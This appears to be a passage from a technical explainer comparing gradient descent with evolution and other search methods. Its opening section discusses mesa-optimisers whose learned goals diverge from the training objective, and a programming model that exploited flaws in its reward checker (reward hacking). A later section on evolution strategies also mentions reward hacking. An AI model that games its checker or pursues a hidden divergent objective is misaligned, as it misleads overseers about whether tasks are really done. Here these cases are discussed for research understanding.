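Evan Hubinger and colleagues applied this distinction to machine learning in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well without being an optimiser in this sense. Training is an optimiser. If the network it produces is also one, they call it a mesa-optimiser. Its objective may differ from the training loss,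 because the two only have to favour similar behaviour on the training data.

The CoinRun agents from the previous section, which ran past the coin to the end of the level, partly fit this description. But they may not have searched through plans or represented a goal, since habits such as "move right and jump over obstacles" would produce the same behaviour. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues found better evidence of internal planning in a chess-playing network, which represented moves two turns ahead, but this does not establish what objective, if any, the network represents.

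Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that training an agent by reinforcement learning does not necessarily make it seek reward. In a policy-gradient update, the reward only scales the change in the parameters, so the network need not receive the reward as an input or represent it. An agent rewarded for picking up litter may therefore learn to seek litter, or just to make the movements that pick it up, without seeking the reward itself.

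Turner also stresses that training can reinforce only what the agent actually does. Suppose an agent could seize control of its own reward, but has only a one-in-a-billion chance of trying in each episode. The expected return includes the enormous reward it would get. But in a run of a million episodes, the chance that it tries even once is only about one in a thousand, so the run will almost certainly never reinforce this behaviour.

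This argument shows that training with rewards does not automatically make a network seek reward, but it does not rule that out. A network that worked out what the checker rewards and aimed for that would earn at least as much reward as one that aimed to complete the task, and more wherever the checker had flaws. The programming model that Baker and colleagues trained found such flaws, and training reinforced its use of them. Which kind of network results depends on the implicit bias of training, and none of the theorems on implicit bias described earlier settles the question.

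Critics also question how much evolution can tell us about this. In the 2023 essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope argued that gradient descent is closer to learning within a lifetime than to evolution. (The "sharp left turn" is a hypothesis that an AI system's abilities will suddenly extend to many new areas while its good behaviour does not.) Gradient descent adjusts a network's parameters directly, whereas evolution changes genes rather than the connections in an adult's brain. Genes influence how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding, but each person's brain learns afresh from that person's own experience. On this view, people today love ice cream because they grew up with it and found it rewarding, not because they are misapplying a goal carried over from an ancestral environment.

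Pope's objection weakens predictions about AI that rest on the details of human evolution, but not the narrower point that a process can select for one thing and produce something that pursues another. The CoinRun experiment supports this point without an analogy to evolution, because gradient updates acted directly on the agents' parameters.

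## How other selection procedures compare with gradient descent

Researchers have proved several inexact equivalences between gradient descent and natural selection, or computer programs modelled on natural selection. Because the equivalences are inexact, theorems about one process don't necessarily carry over to the other. The proofs also differ in what they assume about mutation, selection and population size.

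### The Price equation

Suppose type i makes up a fraction qᵢ of a population and has trait value θᵢ. Its relative fitness wᵢ is its number of offspring per member divided by the population's average. In 1970 George Price split the change in the mean trait, θ̄, into two terms.

1. The offspring of type i make up a fraction qᵢwᵢ of the next generation. If their average trait value is θᵢ + Δθᵢ, the new mean is Σqᵢwᵢ(θᵢ + Δθᵢ).
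2. Subtracting the old mean gives Δθ̄ = Σqᵢ(wᵢ − 1)θᵢ + ΣqᵢwᵢΔθᵢ.
3. Since w averages 1, the first sum is Cov(w, θ), the effect of selection. The second is E(wΔθ), the effect of differences between parents and offspring.
4. The slope of a regression of w on θ is Cov(w, θ)/Var(θ), so the selection term equals the variance of the trait times the slope of fitness.

For example, suppose two equally common types have θ = 0 and θ = 1, with fitnesses of 1 and 1.2. The average fitness is 1.1, so the relative fitnesses are 0.909 and 1.091. If offspring copy their parents exactly, the mean of θ rises by 0.045, from 0.5 to 0.545. This rise equals the variance, 0.25, times the slope, 0.182. If copying errors instead give every offspring of the θ = 1 type a value of 0.9, the second term is −0.055 and the mean falls to 0.491, although selection favours higher values.

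The equation holds for every population because it only rearranges the definition of an average, so it can't imply improvement. If fitnesses are constant and copying is exact, mean fitness rises in every generation. In this example, it rises from 1.1 to 1.109 in the first generation, and the fitter type grows from half the population to 99 per cent in 26 generations. But exact copying never produces a type that was missing at the start.

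### Lande's equation

In the 1970s Russell Lande showed that the selection term is a gradient step when the trait is normally distributed with mean θ̄ and variance V.

1. Let W(θ) be the fitness of an individual with trait θ, and W̄ the population's mean fitness.
2. When θ̄ increases, the normal density at θ changes at a rate of (θ − θ̄)/V times its value. Therefore dW̄/dθ̄ = Cov(W, θ)/V.
3. The selection term is Cov(W, θ)/W̄, which equals V × d(log W̄)/dθ̄.

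Selection therefore moves the mean by one step of gradient ascent on the logarithm of mean fitness, with the population's variance, V, as the step size. With several traits, V is a covariance matrix, and selection cannot move the mean in a direction in which the population does not vary. The derivation assumes that fitness, W, does not depend on the population, so it does not cover frequency-dependent selection.

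Suppose fitness is e^(−θ²/18), which is highest at θ = 0, and the population has a mean of 10 and a variance of 1. The logarithm of mean fitness has a slope of −1, so selection moves the mean from 10 to 9. It also reduces the variance to 0.9. If mutation restores the variance to 1 in every generation, the mean comes within 1 of the peak after 22 generations. Without mutation, this takes 81. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, calls variance the "fuel" on which selection acts.

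In this example, gradient descent can overshoot the peak but selection cannot. With variance V, selection multiplies the mean by 9/(9 + V), which is between 0 and 1. Gradient descent on the corresponding loss, θ²/18, multiplies θ by 1 − η/9. At η = 18, the edge of stability, that factor is −1, while selection with V = 18 multiplies the mean by ⅓. They differ because selection uses the fitness of individuals across the whole population, while gradient descent uses only the slope at one point.

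### Mutating a single network

A selection process can act on a single network instead of a population. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) analyses a program that repeatedly mutates one network. Each time, the program adds an independent Gaussian random number with standard deviation σ to every parameter and computes the change in loss, ΔL. It keeps the mutation with probability min(1, e^(−βΔL)), where β sets the strength of selection, and otherwise restores the old network.

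If the program kept every mutation, the changes would average zero. But it rejects some mutations that raise the loss, and for small mutations this shifts the average change to −(βσ²/2)∇L, which is a gradient descent step with learning rate βσ²/2. If β is infinite, so that the program never accepts a higher loss, the average change still points down the gradient but has length σ/√(2π), whatever the size of the gradient.

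Random movement hides this drift at first. With β = 1,000, σ = 0.0001 and a constant slope of 1, a parameter drifts by 0.000005 per proposal, while its random movement is about 20 times as large. After 40,000 proposals, the drift adds up to 0.2 and the random movement to only about 0.02. In experiments by Whitelam and colleagues, single runs with β = 1,000 looked little like gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 runs did. With infinite β, the averaged parameters of a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters also nearly matched those from gradient descent.

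Whitelam and colleagues conclude that gradient descent and training by mutation have the same convergence and generalisation properties. This is too strong for finite β. On the loss (x² − 1)², gradient descent from x = 0.5 ends at the minimum at x = 1. The mutating network sometimes crosses the local maximum at x = 0, however small its mutations, and in the long run it spends equal time around each of the two minima. The average of x over many runs therefore tends to 0, the position of the local maximum.

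Their formula for the average loss also leaves out a term, so it predicts no change at a minimum, even though mutations there can only raise the loss. On a bowl-shaped loss with N parameters, the noise keeps the average loss N/(2β) above the minimum. For a million parameters and β = 1,000, that gap is 500.

With infinite β, the loss never rises if the program computes it on all the training data, so the second of the four claims holds at every step. Progress is slow in large networks, though, because most mutations point almost at right angles to the gradient. On a loss with equal curvature in all N directions, each proposal removes only about 0.2/N of the distance to the minimum, even with the best mutation size. For a million parameters, halving the distance takes about 3.4 million proposals, whereas gradient descent with the right step size reaches the minimum in one step. Whitelam and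 colleagues acknowledge that on a loss with several valleys, the program is not guaranteed to reach the lowest.

### What symmetry alone implies

The link to the gradient also holds for other acceptance rules. Suppose mutations are equally likely in every direction, and the chance that a mutant replaces its parent depends only on their difference in fitness and rises with it. For very small mutations, this difference depends only on how far the mutation goes along the gradient. A mutation that also moves sideways has an equally likely mirror image that moves the opposite way sideways and has the same chance of replacing the parent. The sideways movements therefore cancel out, and the average step points up the fitness gradient.

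This argument gives the direction of the average step but not its size, which depends on the acceptance rule. It also does not show whether the noise resembles that of SGD. For example, if a model predicts w₁ + w₂ for every input, every batch gives both parameters the same gradient, so SGD never changes w₁ − w₂. Mutations change the two parameters independently, so after 10,000 accepted mutations with a standard deviation of 0.01, w₁ − w₂ has typically moved by about 1.4. The mutated model can fit the data just as well, but mutation lacks SGD's implicit bias towards the solution nearest the starting point.

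### Keeping the best of many mutants

In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic start from a population genetics model in which each mutation spreads or dies out before the next one arises. Their algorithms test random changes separately and keep the best. The authors prove that, where the loss is locally smooth and its gradient is non-zero, the chosen change converges to an SGD step on the same batch as the number of changes tested goes to infinity and the step size goes to zero.

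The number of mutants needed grows very fast with the number of parameters. A change within 60 degrees of the gradient's direction gains at least half as much, to first order, as a gradient step of the same length. With two parameters, one random direction in three is that close. With 100 parameters, the formula given by Kucharavy and colleagues puts it at about one in 20 million. Smaller populations can still make progress, as the same researchers found in experiments on MNIST, but the theorem does not describe the steps those populations take. The theorem also covers only single steps, and it requires a non-zero gradient, which excludes the stationary points where a run might stop.

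### A general formula for updates

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes updates of many kinds as

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

The force f is usually the slope of performance, and the metric M is a matrix that rescales it. The bias b includes momentum, and ξ is noise. In selection, M is the covariance matrix of the traits and f contains the slopes of fitness. In gradient descent, M is η times the identity matrix, while in Newton's method it is the inverse of the Hessian. Adam has a diagonal M and a momentum term.

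The formula can describe any update, even one that increases the loss, because b can hold whatever the other terms leave out. Frank calls it "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts". Guaranteeing improvement requires further conditions. If b and ξ are zero, f is the gradient of performance and M is positive definite, then performance rises at the rate fᵀMf to first order. For a finite step, a theorem such as the descent lemma is still needed to bound the step size.

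Grimmer objects that Frank's formula is "taxonomic rather than generative" because it sorts the parts of an algorithm but does not show which evolutionary process, if any, would produce that algorithm. He also criticises Whitelam and colleagues' model for borrowing its acceptance rule from physics. Shrinking the step size during a run would require weakening selection or lowering the mutation rate on a schedule, and he sees no biological reason for either.

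### Which optimisers can simulate evolution

Grimmer starts from an asexual population with random mutations, in which an organism's fitness does not depend on the rest of the population. He follows a small group within it whose traits have a normal distribution with variance V. Selection moves the group's mean by V times the gradient of log fitness, and mutation adds μ² to the variance in every generation. To keep V at a chosen value, the program follows a randomly chosen part of the group. That choice shifts the mean at random, with variance

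μ² − (V_new − V_old).

This ties the noise to the step-size schedule. With μ² = 0.0001, a constant step size requires noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Halving the step size from 0.01 to 0.005 in one generation raises that generation's standard deviation to 0.071. A warm-up from 0 to 0.01 takes at least 100 generations, because the noise variance cannot be negative.

Plain SGD fits the model with this noise added, but Adam needs further changes. The variance must exist before selection acts on it, so Grimmer removes the current gradient from the average that Adam divides by. Momentum is a bigger obstacle because it can move a parameter when the current gradient is zero, which only random drift can do in the model. Grimmer scales the momentum by how closely it aligns with the current gradient, so it disappears when the two are at right angles (after Adam's rescaling). The altered Adam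 still worked on a standard two-parameter test function with a narrow curved ridge.

These results show that the algorithms simulate evolution, not that they optimise well. Grimmer points out that the model also permits V = 0. The group is then a single individual, so selection has nothing to act on and each generation adds a random mutation. Such a lineage is still an accurate part of the simulated history, but it does not improve on average. The whole population adapts because fitter lineages leave more descendants, and a single run does not include that competition.

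The table sets out how far each result supports the four claims about training.

| Result | Main assumptions | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Whitelam and colleagues | One network, very small Gaussian mutations | The average step follows the loss gradient; with infinite β the loss never rises |
| Symmetry argument | Very small mutations, equally likely in every direction | The average step points up the fitness gradient |
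| Kucharavy and colleagues | Infinitely many mutants, vanishing steps, non-zero gradient | One step matches the SGD step on the same batch |
| Frank | None | A common notation, and none of the four claims |
| Grimmer | Asexual population, fitness unaffected by other organisms, small variance | The average step follows the gradient of log fitness, rescaled by V |

None of these results proves that a run ends at an optimum or that the solution it finds works on new data. Two algorithms can share an update formula and still differ in step size and noise, which determine whether a convergence theorem applies. Several other search procedures have their own theorems.

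### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy tries many random changes to the parameters and moves towards those that earn more reward. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of this method to language models, in which each iteration works as follows.

1. Draw N vectors εᵢ of independent standard Gaussian numbers, one number per parameter.
2. Measure the reward Rᵢ of the model with parameters θ + σεᵢ.
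3. Subtract the mean of the N rewards and divide by their standard deviation, giving Zᵢ.
4. Change θ by α(1/N)ΣZᵢεᵢ, where α sets the step size.

Without the rescaling in step 3, the average update is proportional to the gradient of J(θ) = E[R(θ + σε)], the average reward of the perturbed models. The proof uses the same property of the normal distribution that Lande's equation relies on. For large N, the rescaling changes the length of the average update but not its direction.

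The smoothed objective J has a useful slope even where R has none. If R is 1 when θ is positive and 0 otherwise, its slope at θ = −1 is zero, but with σ = 1 the slope of J there is 0.24. Smoothing can also move the optimum. Suppose R has two bell-shaped peaks far apart, a narrow one with height 1 and standard deviation 0.1, and a broad one with height 0.8 and standard deviation 2. With σ = 1, smoothing lowers the narrow peak to about 0.10 and the broad one to about 0.72, so the maximum of J is at the broad peak.

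If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the curvature of J is at most about 0.48/σ² in any direction, for any network. J therefore has a global smoothness constant, which network losses usually lack, and the basic theorem for SGD applies to the version without rescaling. It guarantees that, with suitable step sizes, the gradient of J becomes small at some point in the run. But the variance of the estimated gradient can be as high as d/(Nσ²), where d is the number of parameters. For a billion parameters, N = 30 and σ = 0.001, this is about 3 × 10¹³, so the theorem's bound on the gradient is useless at that scale.

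In practice the method did much better. Qiu and colleagues changed all the parameters of language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 perturbed copies per iteration. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more copies for networks with at most a few million parameters. In the task, Countdown, the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the seven models.

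| Model | Before | Best of PPO and GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |

The evolution strategy did best on all seven models. It used the same settings for every model, while the reinforcement learning runs had their settings tuned for each model on a small grid. This table covers one task, so it does not show that the evolution strategy is better in general.

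A billion parameters need not make the method a billion times slower. In 2023 Sadhika Malladi and colleagues proved, for a related method and under assumptions about the loss, that the slowdown depends on the effective rank of the Hessian, roughly the number of directions in which the loss curves strongly. Fine-tuning may involve few such directions. The method still moves parameters in the other directions, though this has little effect on the loss. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), which compares this method with GRPO, sets α = σ/2. With 30 copies, a parameter that has no effect on the reward then moves randomly by about 0.09σ per iteration, and typically by σ after 120 iterations. GRPO without weight decay would not change it.

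Qiu and colleagues also report less reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward), and suggest that a distribution of models is harder to push into this than a single model. Smoothing penalises a trick that fails after slight changes to the parameters, but a trick that survives those changes would keep its high reward. *ESSAM* (2026) strengthens the preference for robust solutions by combining an evolution strategy with sharpness-aware training, which looks for parameters whose neighbours also do well.

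### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing uses the acceptance rule that Whitelam and colleagues studied but lowers the temperature T = 1/β during the run. It often accepts worse candidates at high temperatures, which lets it leave a poor local minimum, but rarely accepts them once the temperature is low.

In 1988 Bruce Hajek proved when simulated annealing finds a global minimum of a finite search problem. Let the temperature at step k be c/ln k, and let D be the largest climb needed to reach a lower point from any local minimum that is not global. Under mild conditions on the moves, the probability of being at a global minimum tends to 1 if and only if c is at least D.

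In simulated annealing with temperature T = c/ln k at step k, the probability of accepting a climb of D is e^(−D/T) = k^(−D/c). If c = D, this probability is 1/k, and its sum over all steps is infinite, so the search keeps getting chances to escape. If c = D/2, the probability is 1/k² and the sum is finite, so the search can stay trapped forever.

Cooling slowly enough for Hajek's guarantee to hold takes e²⁰ steps, or about 5 × 10⁸, to reach c/20, and about 2 × 10¹⁷ to reach c/40. For a problem with a million candidates, checking every one would be far quicker. Practitioners usually cool faster, for example by multiplying the temperature by 0.99 at each step. This takes it from c to c/20 in about 300 steps, but Hajek's guarantee no longer applies.

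### Random search

Random search draws candidates independently and keeps the best. The probability that at least one of 300 draws is in the top 1 per cent is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. This holds for any objective and any number of parameters.

The guarantee concerns only rank among random candidates, and the top 1 per cent of randomly initialised networks may all be poor. Getting close to the optimum is much harder. If each of 100 parameters is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and must land within 0.1 of its best value, a draw succeeds with probability at most 0.2¹⁰⁰, about 10⁻⁷⁰.

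Random search has a guarantee for new data that is easy to obtain. If researchers fix the 300 candidates before looking at the data, the uniform convergence bound from earlier applies to a class of only 300 functions. With 10,000 examples, the measured and true error rates of the chosen candidate differ by at most 0.022, with 95 per cent probability.

### Exponential weights

The exponential weights algorithm repeatedly chooses among K options. Each option has a loss between 0 and 1 in each round, and all the losses become known after the choice. The algorithm gives every option a starting weight of 1 and chooses each with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it multiplies each option's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is that option's loss in the round. The following steps bound its expected regret against the best fixed option, the same measure as in the results on Adam.

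1. If the best option's total loss is L_best, its final weight is e^(−ηL_best), and the sum of all the weights is at least that large.
2. The sum starts at K. In each round its logarithm changes by at most −η times the algorithm's expected loss, plus η²/8.
3. Over T rounds, combining the two gives a regret of at most (ln K)/η + ηT/8.
4. The best η makes this √(T·ln K/2).

With 100 options and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 152, or 0.015 per round. It holds for every sequence of losses, even one chosen by an opponent, provided the opponent fixes each round's losses before seeing that round's random choice. The losses need not be smooth or convex. But the bound guarantees only that the procedure will do almost as well as the best option on the list, and all the options may be bad.

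The algorithm also needs a weight for every option. A network with a million parameters, each either 1 or −1, has 2^1,000,000 settings. The bound would fall to 0.01 per round after about 3.5 billion rounds, but no computer could store the weights.

Selection among types that reproduce by exact copying follows the same rule, because each type's share grows in proportion to its fitness. If that fitness is e^(−ηℓ), selection is identical to exponential weights. In 2014 Erick Chastain and colleagues extended the link to sexual reproduction. When selection is weak and mating mixes the genes thoroughly, each gene behaves like a player using a version of exponential weights to choose among its alleles, and every player's payoff is the organism's fitness.

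A population can fail to reach the best combination of alleles even when every gene has low regret. In the two-gene example from the previous section, AB is the fittest combination, but A does well only alongside B. If B is rare, allele a does better than A, and each gene can settle on its worse allele without regret. Shrinking all the fitness differences to make selection weak does not change this.

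### No free lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that no search method beats another on average over all possible objectives. Their "no free lunch" theorem applies to finite sets of candidates and values, and to methods that learn about the objective only by evaluating candidates, never the same one twice. If every possible objective is equally likely, all such methods have the same distribution of results after any given number of evaluations.

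With three candidates and values of 0 or 1, there are eight possible objectives. A method that evaluates two of the candidates finds a 1 for six of the eight, even if it uses the first value to choose the second candidate. The first value doesn't improve that choice, because each remaining candidate is still equally likely to have a value of 0 or 1.

The guarantees for random search and annealing are consistent with this, since they hold for every objective and do not imply an advantage over other methods. A method can have an advantage on the objectives people care about, because those are not a typical sample of all possible ones. In a network, a slight change to the parameters usually changes the loss only slightly. Such gradual change is rare among all possible functions. Of all the ways to assign 0 or 1 to a row of 1,000 points, only about one in 10²⁷⁷ switches value ten times or fewer.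 Any proof that gradient descent does better than blind search therefore has to assume some structure of this kind, as the descent lemma does with its smoothness constant.
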